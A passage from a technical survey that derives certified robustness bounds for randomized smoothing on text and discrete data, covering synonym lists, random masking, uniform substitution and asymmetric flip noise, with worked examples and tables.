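Longer lists overlap more, which shrinks the gap between the columns, but they also include words that are less suitable, which the classifier handles worse. If every list were the entire vocabulary, the loss would be zero, but the classifier would see only random words. Chen and colleagues make a related point that the synonym certificate is hard to extend to the whole vocabulary because the replacements would usually destroy the sentence's meaning.

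The certified figures also imply that the lists overlap heavily. A lead can be at most 1, so the product of all the overlaps in a certified review must be above one half. If 40 words in a review have imperfect overlaps, those overlaps must average more than about 0.98. Lists that share only 8 words in 10 would be useless against an attacker who can change every word.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, object that drawing uniformly from a set of synonyms is unrealistic. They give closer synonyms a higher probability, so "good" is more likely to be replaced by "excellent" than by "admirable". This is a reason to expect better accuracy from non-uniform noise, but it doesn't undermine the theorem, because the defender chooses the noise and the theorem makes no assumption about how likely the attacker is to pick each synonym. The theorem does assume that the attacker only substitutes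 words from the synonym table, and Ye and colleagues leave attacks with other words to future work.

### Lists of different lengths

Suppose "slow" still has 10 words in its list but "sluggish" has 20, and they share 8. Each shared word has probability 0.1 under the clean input and 0.05 under the altered one, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The two words found only in the list for "slow" still account for the first 0.2 of p. Beyond that, p' increases by half as much as p, so the bound is (p − 0.2)/2.

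Using the equal-size formula here would produce a false certificate. At p = 0.9 it gives a lower bound of 0.7 on p', but the worst classifier has p' = 0.35. Even p = 1 guarantees only p' ≥ 0.4. If the attack goes from the list of 20 to the list of 10, the formula's bound is lower than necessary.

| Words in clean list | Words in altered list | Shared | Correct bound, if positive | Correct bound at p = 0.9 | Equal-size formula at p = 0.9 |
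|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | p − 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | (p − 0.2)/2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 2(p − 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the clean list has 10 items, the other list has 20, and they have 8 in common, the total variation distance is 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.6. It is a mistake to use the fraction of the clean list outside the overlap, which is only 0.2, as the distance. At p = 0.9, subtracting the true distance gives a bound of 0.3, which is valid in both directions.

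If the clean input's set has N copies and the changed input's set has N', the correct bound is max(0, (N/N')(p − (1 − ω))), where ω is still the shared fraction of the clean set. When several positions change, the overlaps multiply, and so do the size ratios. An intermediate lemma in the appendix of Ye and colleagues' paper includes these ratios, which then become 1 under the assumption that the sets are equal in size.

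That premise also makes the attacker's best choice easy to find. Without it, sorting by overlap alone may not find the worst sentence. For example, a substitute whose list has 20 words and shares 8 gives a bound of (p − 0.2)/2, while one whose list has 10 words and shares 6 gives p − 0.4. The shorter list is worse for the defender when p is below 0.6, and the longer one is worse when p is above 0.6.

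An attacker who can add or remove items can make the two sets differ in size. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) studies a vote among models trained on random samples of a dataset, so the dataset plays the role of the input. Each sample is a series of independent draws, and the attacker may insert, delete or modify training examples. The paper's bound has the form above, with the overlap and the size ratio for one draw each raised to the power of the number of draws. For one draw, with datasets of 10 and 20 examples that share 8, the bound is (p − 0.2)/2.

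*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies 3D shapes, stored as sets of points, from random subsets of their points. With 10 points and subsets of two, there are 45 possible pairs. Deleting a point leaves 36 of them, and the certificate requires the winning class to lead by more than 0.2. Adding a point keeps all 45 but creates 10 more, so each original pair is drawn less often, and the required lead is 10/45, or about 0.22. Modifying a point replaces nine of the 45 pairs with nine others, and the required lead is twice the fraction removed, or 0.4.

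## Showing only a random subset of the words: hypergeometric counts

The last of these point-cloud cases, where the attacker modifies points without adding or removing any, has a close counterpart in text. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed noise that keeps k of the n positions, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. They designed it for images, where each position is a pixel, so an attacker who alters all three colour values of one pixel uses one unit of the budget. In a sentence, each position is a word. With k = 2, one noisy copy of "the film was slow but never dull" keeps "film" and "dull" in their places and masks the other five words.

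A copy that hides every changed word could have come from either input, and the certificate depends only on how often this happens.

The base classifier should be able to distinguish a mask from real content. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi store each shade s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a masked pixel as (0, 0), which differs from every shade. For sequences of words or bytes, adding one new symbol to the vocabulary is enough.

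### The proof, line by line

The proof compares x and x' under the same draw of visible positions, although a real defender never runs the two together. The comparison is valid because the draw does not depend on the words, so every set of positions is equally likely for x and x'.

Begin by splitting each probability according to whether the visible positions include a changed one:

p = Pr(label on x, no change visible) + Pr(label on x, some change visible)

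p' = Pr(label on x', no change visible) + Pr(label on x', some change visible)

When no change is visible, the two inputs agree at every visible position and have masks everywhere else. The two noisy copies are then the same text, so the base classifier treats them alike, and the first terms on the two lines are equal. Subtracting one line from the other gives

p' = p − Pr(label on x, some change visible) + Pr(label on x', some change visible)

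The last term cannot be negative, so p' is at least p minus the middle term. The middle term is the probability that two things happen together, which is at most the probability of either one alone. Therefore

p' ≥ p − Pr(some change visible)

If we drop the middle term instead of the last one, the same steps give the upper bound p' ≤ p + Pr(some change visible). Both bounds hold for every label, and Pr(some change visible) does not depend on the classifier.

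### Counting the subsets

If a sentence has n = 20 words and k = 4 are visible, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways to pick the four visible positions in order. This counts each set of four positions 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 times, once for every order, so there are 116,280 / 24 = 4,845 different sets. This number is the binomial coefficient C(20, 4).

If the attacker changes one word, a set misses the change when all four positions come from the other 19. There are C(19, 4) = 3,876 such sets, which is 80% of the total, so the changed word is visible in the remaining 20%. For r changes, the general formula is

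Δ(r) = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

If an attacker changes fewer than r words, more of the possible subsets contain none of the changed words, so the bound Δ(r) also holds for smaller attacks. Levine and Feizi prove that changing at most r words cannot move the probability of any label by more than Δ(r).

| Changed words | Sets of four that miss them all | Δ(r) | Lowest p' if p = 0.9 | Lowest p' if p = 1 |
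|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 3,060 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 2,380 | 0.509 | 0.391 | 0.491 |

A label with p = 0.9 keeps its majority after two changes but may lose it after three. Even a label that the base classifier returns on every copy has no guarantee against three changes, since the lower bound on its probability is then 0.491, which is below one half.

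The visible words are drawn without replacement from the changed and unchanged words, so the number of changed words among them follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability of seeing j changed words is C(r, j) × C(n − r, k − j) / C(n, k). With three changes, 2,380 of the 4,845 sets contain no changed words, 2,040 contain one, 408 contain two and 17 contain all three. The certificate uses only the first count, 2,380. It counts every copy that shows a changed word equally against the defender, although a real classifier would often label a copy with only one changed word correctly.

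The count includes only positions that the attacker can change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the formula to chatbot prompts and assumes that the attacker cannot alter certain structural tokens, so n is the number of remaining tokens. *RobustMask* uses the same count for text ranking but includes an additional factor that must be justified separately.

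### Why p alone gives nothing better

Although the proof discarded two terms, Neyman and Pearson's lemma implies that a more careful argument could not improve the result. Suppose the attacker changes two of the 20 words. Of the 4,845 copies of the clean sentence, 1,785 show at least one original word that the attacker replaced. The altered sentence cannot produce these copies, but it produces each of the other 3,060 with the same probability as the clean sentence does.

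This is the case of two equal-sized sets again, with an overlap probability of 3,060/4,845, so the worst-case curve is

p' = max(0, p − Δ(r))

The short proof had therefore already found the exact answer wherever p is at least Δ(r).

The following classifier attains the bound. It returns the label on all 1,785 copies that only the clean sentence can produce and on 2,576 of the shared copies, and it returns a different label on every other text. For the clean sentence, it returns the label on 4,361 copies, so p is 0.900. For the attacked sentence, it returns the label on only the 2,576 shared copies, so p' is 0.532, the value in the table.

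Levine and Feizi proved the bound but did not examine whether it was tight. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the lemma-based proof and a planted classifier of this kind in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*.

### Showing half the words certifies nothing

For a single changed word, the formula simplifies to Δ(1) = k/n, because each position is visible in a fraction k/n of the copies. The lowest possible p' is then p − k/n, which is at most 1 − k/n. It must exceed one half to guarantee a majority, so if the noise shows half the words or more (k ≥ n/2), no value of p can certify even one changed word.

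A plausible classifier behind this limit is one that calls a review positive unless the word "awful" is visible. On a clean review without that word, p is 1. If an attacker writes "awful" at one position, the classifier returns "negative" on every copy that shows that position, which is at least half of them. The earlier example, in which the noise masked each of seven words with probability one half, failed for the same reason.

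Comparing the winner with the runner-up doesn't help, because the lead would have to be more than 2Δ(r) and cannot exceed 1. A detector with a lower threshold τ can show more of the words. It requires p − k/n ≥ τ, so with τ = 0.1 it can show up to 90% of them.

The rule is a quick way to check published figures. Scholten and colleagues tested 1,024-pixel images with at most 500 pixels visible, noting that neither masking scheme they compared can certify anything when more than 512 are visible. By contrast, *MaskPure* (2024) lists a certificate of one changed word for an earlier defence, but no argument from p alone can support that certificate because the defence masks only 40% of the text.

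Below the limit, a certificate could in principle cover more changes if we show fewer words, as in these values for a 20-word sentence.

| Words shown | p must exceed, for one change | Most changes certifiable, at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | impossible | 0 |

But p falls when the base classifier is given too few words. A single word rarely shows whether a review is positive, so the nine changes in the top row can rarely be certified in practice. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi found the best compromise at 40 or 45 visible pixels out of 784, where the median certificate covered eight pixels.

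How far p falls also depends on what the noise does to the positions it doesn't show. Levine and Feizi compared masking with the noise of Lee and colleagues, which replaces a value with a random different one without marking the replacement. Their example was a photograph with 150,528 colour values, each treated as a position. To certify one change when p is about 0.6, masking can leave 14,521 values visible, or 9.6%, and random replacement can keep each value with probability 0.1, so both preserve about the same share of the image. But if all images are equally likely, a masked copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original and a randomly replaced copy only about 50,590, because the base classifier cannot tell which of its values are genuine. Real photographs are far from equally likely, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it is a reason to expect a higher p from masking.

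### Masking each word independently

Instead of fixing the number of visible words, the noise can decide separately for each position, masking it with probability m. All r changed words are then hidden with probability m × m × … × m, so the loss is

Δ = 1 − m^r

The rest of the proof stays the same. Copies no longer all have equal probabilities, since a copy with three visible words has a different probability from one with five. But a copy that hides every change is still equally likely under x and x', and a copy that shows a change is still possible under only one of them. Chen and colleagues obtain the formula by sorting the copies into these groups and filling them greedily, and Scholten and colleagues use the same groups.

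With m = 0.8, the noise leaves four of 20 words visible on average, so it is comparable to the fixed-size scheme with k = 4.

| Changed words | Δ, exactly four of 20 shown | Δ, each word masked with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.590 |

Independent masking has the smaller loss from the second change on, and at p = 1 it certifies three changes instead of two.

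The gap comes from drawing without replacement. When exactly four of the 20 words are visible, 16 are masked, so the first changed word is masked with probability 16/20, or 0.8. If it is masked, 15 masks remain for the other 19 positions, so the second changed word is masked with probability 15/19, or 0.789. If both are masked, the probability for the third is 14/18, or 0.778. The probability that all three are masked is the product, 0.491. Under independent masking, every factor is 0.8 and the product is 0.512. *RS-Del* (2023) proves the general inequality by comparing the products factor by factor, and credits the first proof, for a related kind of noise, to *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023).

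Independent masking mixes copies with many and few visible words, which favours the defender and gives another way to understand the gap. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to show two words or six. The probability that three changed words all stay hidden is 0.716 with two visible words and 0.319 with six, for an average of 0.518. This is higher than the 0.491 for noise that always shows four words, because going from four visible words to two raises the probability more than going from four to six lowers it.

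This advantage assumes that both schemes give the same p, which may not hold for short texts. With m = 0.8 and 20 words, the noise masks the entire sentence with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. All fully masked 20-word sentences look the same, so a deterministic base classifier gives them all the same label. For a sentence with any other label, p can be at most 0.9885. Certifying three changes requires p above 0.988, so such a sentence gets the extra change in the table only if p is between 0.988 and 0.9885.

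The two schemes hardly differ in longer texts. With eight of 40 words visible, Δ(3) is 0.498, so the fixed-size scheme also certifies three changes at p = 1. With 200 of 1,000 words visible, Δ(3) is 0.4884, compared with 0.4880 for independent masking.

The independent formula doesn't contain n, so the largest certifiable budget depends only on m and is the largest r for which m^r is above one half. *RS-Del* deletes words or bytes instead of masking them, but its bound for substitutions has the same form, with m as the deletion probability. *RS-Del* lists a ceiling of 6 changes when m is 90%, 68 when m is 99% and 692 when m is 99.9%. A longer text does not raise these ceilings unless the noise also hides a larger share of it. For example, if the noise always shows four words, the ceiling rises from 2 changes in a 20-word text to 15 in a 100-word text.

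### Keeping a label among the top few

Search engines and image-recognition services often return several answers, and it may be enough for the right one to stay on the list. Jia and colleagues extended the ablation certificate to a smoothed classifier that returns the L most likely labels.

To push a label off this list, the attacker has to raise L other labels to its level. Applying the theorem to each competitor separately is too pessimistic, because it allows every one of them to gain Δ(r). The gains come from copies that only x' can produce, and the base classifier returns one label per copy, so each copy can add to only one competitor's gain.

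We can turn this into a bound by treating several competitors as one. The event that the base classifier returns any label from a given group is an event like any other, so its probability can rise by at most Δ(r). After the attack, the weakest member of the group has at most the group's average. Let q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q_L be the probabilities of the L strongest competitors on the clean input. The label stays on the list if

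p − Δ(r) > (q₁ + … + q_t + Δ(r)) / t, for at least one t from 1 to L

Suppose a label has p = 0.5, its strongest competitors have 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker can change one of 20 words with four visible, so Δ(1) = 0.2. The label may fall to 0.3 and the strongest competitor may rise to 0.4, so the label could lose first place. To push it out of the top two, the attacker has to lift both competitors above it. With t = 1 the condition is 0.3 > 0.1 + 0.2, which just fails. With t = 2 it is 0.3 > (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, which holds. The label stays in the top two because the attacker can distribute only 0.2 between the competitors, enough to bring both to 0.25 but no higher.

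Returning more labels also relaxes the one-half rule. If p = 1, the competitors start at zero probability and the lowest of any L of them can reach at most Δ(r)/L, so the certificate holds if Δ(r) is below L/(L + 1). This limit is 0.75 for a list of three labels. With four of 20 words visible, Δ(5) is 0.718, so the certificate can cover five changes instead of two. On ImageNet photographs with five changed pixels, Jia and colleagues certified the correct label as one of the top three for 69.2% of test images, and as the top label for 60.8%.

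#### Rounding to whole copies

Jia and colleagues also use the fact that the copies are equally likely. A deterministic base classifier returns each label on a whole number of copies, so every label's probability is a multiple of 1/C(n, k). They can therefore round a lower bound on p from sampling up to the next multiple, and round upper bounds for competing labels down.

With two of seven words visible there are 21 copies, and certifying one change requires p above 0.786. A lower bound of 0.77 on p is enough to certify the change because the number of copies on which the classifier returns the label must be a whole number. Since 0.77 × 21 is 16.17, that number is at least 17, so p is at least 17/21, or about 0.810.

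Such gains are rare in practice. With only 21 copies, the defender could classify all of them instead of estimating. With four of 20 words visible, rounding adds at most 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. *RS-Del* shows that the gain is at most one over the length of the input, as long as the noise hides some positions and shows others. For files of 1,000 bytes or more, this is negligible compared with the sampling error. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on their image datasets when the classifier returned one label. Rounding is also invalid for a detector that returns scores between 0 and 1, because its average score need not be a multiple of 1/C(n, k).

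#### What "almost tight" means

When the smoothed classifier returns a single label, the certificate of Jia and colleagues is tight. If the certificate covers at most r changes, then with r + 1 changes the label loses or ties for some base classifier that agrees with all the estimated probabilities. When the smoothed classifier returns several labels, they can construct such a base classifier only for r + 2 changes. The best possible certificate therefore covers either r or r + 1 changes, and "almost tight" refers to this uncertainty of one change.

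The uncertainty arises because copies are indivisible. The worst classifier has to raise several competitors to a common level, which may not correspond to a whole number of copies. If two equal competitors share five copies, one gets three and the other two, although under the formula each could get 2.5. The one with two copies may then fall just short of the label, so the attack fails even though the formula could not rule it out. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because there is always a region with exactly the required probability.

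One more changed word closes the gap. Rounding leaves each competitor less than one copy short, and the extra change takes at least one more copy from the label if enough unchanged words remain to fill the other visible positions. With thousands of copies, a shortfall this small will seldom decide the outcome, so the formula's r will usually be the best possible certificate for a list of labels too.

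## Replacing words at random: counting the likelihood-ratio classes

Unlike masking, uniform substitution doesn't show the base classifier where a word is missing. It keeps each word with probability a and replaces it with each of the other V − 1 words with probability b = (1 − a)/(V − 1). A noisy copy of the clean input may by chance contain the word an attacker would have chosen. Every text of the right length can therefore come from both x and x', so we can no longer divide the copies into those that show a change and those that hide it. They instead fall into a series of classes ordered by likelihood ratio, and computing the certificate requires the probability mass of each class.

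### Only the changed positions count

The noise treats each position independently, so, as in the one-word example, the unchanged positions cancel out of the likelihood ratio and their probabilities sum to one in the masses. Chen and colleagues prove both steps in their reduction lemma, which turns a problem about n words into one about the r changed words. For a seven-word sentence with V = 4 and two changes, the 16,384 possible copies reduce to 16 pairs of words, each standing for 1,024 copies.

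Under uniform substitution, the certificate doesn't depend on the length n. For example, the smallest p that certifies two changes is the same for a seven-word sentence and a seven-hundred-word article. The loss does depend on n when the noise leaves exactly k words visible.

### The size of a class

Let a noisy copy differ from x at i of the r changed positions and from x' at j of them. Each changed position is in one of three states:

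- It has the word from x. This happens at r − i positions.
- It has the word from x'. This happens at r − j positions.
- It has some other word. This happens at the remaining i + j − r positions.

No position can match both inputs, because the inputs differ there, so i + j is always at least r.

To count the copies with a given i and j, first choose which i positions differ from x, in C(r, i) ways. Among those i, choose the r − j that match x', in C(i, r − j) ways. Each position left over can hold any of the V − 2 words that appear in neither input at that position. The number of copies is therefore

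C(r, i) × C(i, r − j) × (V − 2)^(i+j−r)

Each of these copies has probability a^(r−i) b^i under x and a^(r−j) b^j under x', counting only the changed positions. Multiplying by the number of copies gives the two masses, and dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio

(a/b)^(j−i)

(With V = 2 there are no other words, so the last factor in the count is 1 if i + j = r and 0 otherwise.)

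The ratio depends only on the difference j − i, which lies between −r and r. Pairs (i, j) with the same difference form one class, so there are at most 2r + 1 classes. Bojchevski and colleagues reach this number by treating the three states as the outcomes of a three-sided die, rolled once for each changed position. The sides have probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b under x. The vocabulary size affects these probabilities but not the number of classes. Their construction also covers noise that keeps some values more often than others, which requires more classes.

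### Two changed words, worked through

Suppose the input is "slow dull" and the vocabulary is the same four words as before ("slow", "brisk", "dull" and "tense"), with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1. The attacker changes both words and submits "brisk tense".

| i | j | Copies | Example | Mass under x | Mass under x' | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | "slow dull" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 49 |
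| 1 | 2 | 4 | "slow brisk" | 0.28 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | "slow tense" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | "dull slow" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | "brisk slow" | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | "brisk tense" | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1/49 |

The two rows with ratio 1 merge, which leaves five classes. Their masses under x, from the highest ratio to the lowest, are 0.49, 0.28, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.01. Under x', the masses are the same numbers in reverse order, because exchanging the two inputs inverts every ratio.

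To find the least p that certifies two changes, we fill the classes in this order until the total under x' reaches one half.

| Classes filled, down to ratio | Total under x | Total under x' |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 1/7 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 1/49 | 1 | 1 |

The total under x' is 0.23 after the first three classes and passes one half in the next, which has ratio 1/7. Reaching one half takes another 0.27 from this class. Each unit of p' there adds 1/7 of a unit to p, so p rises by 0.27/7, or about 0.0386. The least p is about 0.9886, compared with 0.929 for one change.

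To see why the requirement is so strict, suppose the base classifier returns the label on every copy except "brisk tense", the attacker's text. The noise turns the clean input into "brisk tense" once in 100 draws, so p is 0.99. But it leaves the attacker's text unchanged 49 times in 100, so p' is only 0.51. If the classifier also fails on a few copies that contain just one of the attacker's words, the label loses its majority.

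For larger budgets, it is easier to add one changed position at a time than to evaluate the binomial coefficients. Let M(d) be the mass under x of the class with j − i = d. Adding a changed position raises d by one if the copy keeps the word from x there, lowers it by one if the copy has the word from x', and otherwise leaves it alone. The new masses are therefore

new M(d) = a M(d − 1) + (1 − a − b) M(d) + b M(d + 1)

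The masses for one change are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One step from these gives the five masses above for two changes. Two more steps give a smallest p of about 0.9958 for three changes and about 0.99914 for four.

### Counting over all positions

Lee and colleagues derived the same certificate using more classes. They grouped copies by how many positions differ from x and how many differ from x', counted over the whole input. All copies in a class therefore have the same probability under x and the same probability under x', so the class's mass under either input is easy to compute as the number of copies times their common probability. But the linear program requires only equal likelihood ratios within a class, so this grouping is much finer than necessary. A seven-word sentence with two changes has 31 of these classes instead of five.

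The difference is much larger for images. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so there are at most 150,529² classes, or about 23 billion. Small budgets give far fewer, but even one changed value gives 451,584 classes, with only three different likelihood ratios among them. For a given budget, the computation needed to find all the class sizes grows with the cube of n. Lee and colleagues report that each combination of a and r took about four days to compute at this size. For the handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, each combination took less than a second.

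The four-day computation needs to run only once for each image size, because the stored values can be reused for every image of that size. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that this does not help when the input size varies, as it does for sequences. They were interested in graphs, where each possible link between two nodes is a position. A citation network of 2,810 papers has about 7.9 million positions. Their shorter count reproduced the ImageNet certificates in 2.5 milliseconds, while a looser certificate in the same comparison took 28 milliseconds.

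The worst-case curve depends on r but not on n, so one can also apply the longer formula of Lee and colleagues to an imaginary input that contains only the r changed positions. The formula's sum then has a single term, which equals the class size derived above.

### Exact integers and safe rounding

A count over all positions also involves numbers that the ordinary floating-point format can't represent. With a = 0.2, the probability that the noise leaves a whole photograph unchanged is 0.2^(150,528), or about 10^(−105,215). The smallest positive numbers in this format are near 10^(−324), so a program would store the probability as zero. The class sizes are too large for the same format.

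The usual remedy is to store logarithms. Lee and colleagues reject it because the rounding errors then have no controlled bound. The natural logarithm of the probability above is about −242,000, and standard double precision stores a number of that size with an error of up to about 10^(−11). This gives the probability a relative error of up to about the same size. Such a tiny error may do no harm, but the program combines many of these terms, and a certificate is supposed to be a proof, so the total error needs a bound.

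They solve this by working with integers. They choose a as a whole percentage and multiply both a and b by 100(V − 1), which makes them integers. Every probability is then an integer over a common denominator, and languages such as Python can handle integers of any length. For ImageNet the denominator has more than 660,000 digits, which helps explain the four days.

In the two-word example, the denominator can be as small as 100, and the class masses under x are 49/100, 28/100, 18/100, 4/100 and 1/100. The smallest p is then exactly 173/175. With the shorter count, exact fractions take very little computation, so there is little reason to risk rounding errors. Bojchevski and colleagues also use a library with more digits of precision than ordinary floating point.

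In the class where the total under x' reaches one half, Lee and colleagues calculate how many copies to include and round up to a whole number. In the example, the class with ratio 1/7 has four copies, each with probability 0.07 under x'. Reaching 0.27 takes 3.86 copies, which they would round up to four, giving a least p of 0.99 instead of 0.9886. The result is slightly stricter than necessary but still valid. For a photograph, the difference is negligible because a single copy has almost no probability.

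They then convert the result to a decimal with 20 places, again rounding up. The rounding direction matters most for large budgets, where the least p is close to 1. For four changes in the running example, it is 0.99914. Rounding this to the nearest thousandth gives 0.999, which would certify an input with p = 0.9991 even though its worst-case p' is 0.4855. Rounding up to three places gives 1.000, which is safe but useless, so the program has to keep more digits. A computed lower bound on p' should be rounded down.

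### A unanimous base classifier

Under uniform substitution, p = 1 guarantees p' = 1 for every budget, because the clean input can produce every possible text. Chen and colleagues contrast this with independent masking, where p = 1 guarantees only p' = m^r. They compare substitution to Gaussian noise, whose certified radius also grows without limit as p approaches 1.

This guarantee can disappear very quickly below p = 1. On the last piece of the curve,

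p' = 1 − (1 − p)(a/b)^r

so the slope is (a/b)^r, which is huge for a realistic vocabulary. Chen and colleagues use a tokenizer with 50,257 entries. If the noise keeps each token with probability 0.75, then a/b is 150,768. For one changed token, the guarantee drops from 1 to 0.25 while p falls by only five millionths. To keep a guaranteed majority, the base classifier may fail on at most about three noisy copies in a million.

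Masking with m = 0.25 leaves the same share of the text visible and guarantees 0.25 at p = 1. Substitution from a large vocabulary therefore gives almost the same guarantee as masking, except when p is within a few millionths of 1.

### A large vocabulary turns substitution into masking

Chen and colleagues prove that, for every budget, if a stays fixed while V grows, the worst-case curve approaches the curve for independent masking with m = 1 − a at every p below 1. At p = 1, the substitution bound remains 1 for any vocabulary size.

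As b shrinks towards zero, random replacement almost never produces the attacker's word. A changed position then contains either the original word or an unrelated one. An unrelated word is equally likely under x and x', so it conceals the change as well as a mask would. If all r changed positions contain unrelated words, the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of this approaches (1 − a)^r, the probability that masking hides every change.

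The remaining copies of x nearly all show at least one original word and none of the attacker's. x' could never produce such copies under masking, but under substitution it rarely does. With a = 0.2, V = 10,000 and two changes, these copies have total probability 0.36 under x and 0.00013 under x'. The worst classifier can therefore obtain the first 0.36 of p while adding almost nothing to p', which matches the masking loss of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

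The least p for a majority moves towards the masking value as the vocabulary grows:

| Vocabulary | One change, a = 0.2 | Two changes, a = 0.2 | One change, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.612 | 0.691 | 0.977 |
| 100 words | 0.692 | 0.844 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 words | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.99998 |
| Masking, m = 1 − a | 0.700 | 0.860 | impossible |

The last column corresponds to masking that shows 70% of the words, which can never certify a majority. Substitution at the same rate can always do so in principle, but with 10,000 possible replacement words, the classifier must return the same label on all but about two copies in 100,000.

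Small vocabularies give much better certificates at the same p, which helps with data such as black-and-white pixels but is of little use for text. Chen and colleagues prove that enlarging the vocabulary never raises the curve when a is fixed and is at least one over the size of the smaller vocabulary.

### When substitution is never worse at equal p

In every row of the table, substitution never needs a larger p than masking. Chen and colleagues prove that this always holds when a is at least b, or equivalently when a is at least 1/V. Under this condition, substitution certifies at least as many changes as masking if the two kinds of noise keep words at the same rate and give the same p.

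Their proof produces uniform substitution from masking in two steps. The first step masks each word with probability 1 − a. The second replaces every mask with a word drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and redraws each visible word in the same way with probability b/a. With a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and the input "slow", masking leaves the word visible with probability 0.7. One seventh of that, or 0.1, is redrawn, along with the 0.3 that was masked. This 0.4 is divided equally among the four words in the vocabulary, so each gets 0.1. "Slow" also keeps the 0.6 that was never redrawn, so its total is 0.7 and each other word's is 0.1, as in uniform substitution.

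The second step uses only the masked copy, so any base classifier for substituted text can become a base classifier for masked text by performing that step before voting. Its p and p' stay the same. The minimization for masking therefore includes every pair of values that is possible under substitution, and its minimum cannot be higher.

If a is smaller than b, the redrawing probability b/a would exceed 1, so the construction doesn't work and the result can fail. Suppose the noise keeps a word with probability 0.1 and replaces it with each of the other two words in a three-word vocabulary with probability 0.45. Because a/b is below 1, the filling order reverses and the copies that match x' come first. For one change and p = 0.5, the substitution bound is 0.15, while masking with m = 0.9 guarantees 0.4. Noise that usually changes the original word still gives information about it, because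 seeing "brisk" suggests that the input was something else. At a = b = 1/V, the noisy copy is independent of the input. The curve is then p' = p, which certifies any number of changes, but only because the smoothed classifier ignores its input.

For text the condition hardly matters, since even a vocabulary of 10,000 words requires only that a be at least 0.0001. But the guaranteed advantage is very small. For one change, the middle piece of the substitution curve is p' = p − a + b, which is b higher than the masking curve. Chen and colleagues compared the two certificates at 12 combinations of noise level and p, using their 50,257-token vocabulary and a detection threshold of 0.000046. The number of certified changes was the same in 11. In the other, with a = 0.75 and p = 0.93754, substitution certified two changes and masking only one, because masking needs p to be 0.000006 higher to certify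 two. The base classifier may also reach a different p under each kind of noise, which the theorem does not cover, and any such difference would matter more than an advantage this small.

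## Noise that treats positions or values differently

For uniform substitution, the worst-case curve depends only on how many positions the attacker changes. If the noise keeps some values more often than others, two attacks that change the same number of positions can require different values of p. The budget r alone no longer determines the worst altered input, so the certificate also has to consider which positions the attacker changes and what values replace the originals.

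### Why ones and zeros need different noise

The citation network that Bojchevski and colleagues studied has 2,810 papers and only about 8,000 links, each stored as a one among millions of zeros. Flipping each position with probability 0.01 would remove 1% of the real links and add about 79,000 false ones. The false links would obscure the real ones, since each paper would gain an average of 28 false links and has only six real ones on average.

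The noise therefore has two flip rates. Let f₊ be the probability that a zero becomes a one, and f₋ the probability that a one becomes a zero. With f₊ = 0.00002 and f₋ = 0.4, the noise removes 40% of the links but adds only about 160 false links.

The same problem arises with the papers' abstracts. The dataset stores each abstract as a list of ones and zeros showing which of 2,879 dictionary words it contains, about 50 on average. Flipping every entry with probability 0.1 removes about five of these words and adds about 280 others. This was the highest rate that kept accuracy reasonable when ones and zeros were flipped with equal probability, and the resulting certificates covered an average of 2.03 changed entries. When words were added with probability f₊ = 0.01 and deleted with probability f₋ = 0.6, the certificates covered an average of 9.99 deleted words or 3.38 added words.

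These results need two numbers because the budget has separate limits for additions and deletions. The attacker may turn at most r_a zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros.

### Counting flips with the Poisson-binomial distribution

As before, the positions the attacker leaves unchanged cancel out. At each changed position, one input has a one and the other has a zero, so a noisy copy matches exactly one of them. Let q be the number of changed positions where the copy differs from x, so q is between 0 and r_a + r_d.

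With two flip rates, one might expect the likelihood ratio to depend on which positions flipped as well as how many, but it doesn't. Suppose the attacker adds a word. A copy without the word has ratio (1 − f₊)/f₋, and a copy with it has ratio f₊/(1 − f₋). Going from the former to the latter multiplies the ratio by

f₊ f₋ / ((1 − f₊)(1 − f₋))

If the attacker deletes a word instead, a copy that still has the word has ratio (1 − f₋)/f₊, and a copy that has lost it has ratio f₋/(1 − f₊). The flip multiplies the ratio by the same factor as for an added word, so the ratio depends only on q and there are r_a + r_d + 1 classes. If f₊ + f₋ is below 1, the factor is also below 1, and the greedy solution fills the classes in the order q = 0, 1, 2, …. If f₊ + f₋ equals 1, a noisy entry equals 1 with the same probability whatever the input, so all the ratios equal 1.

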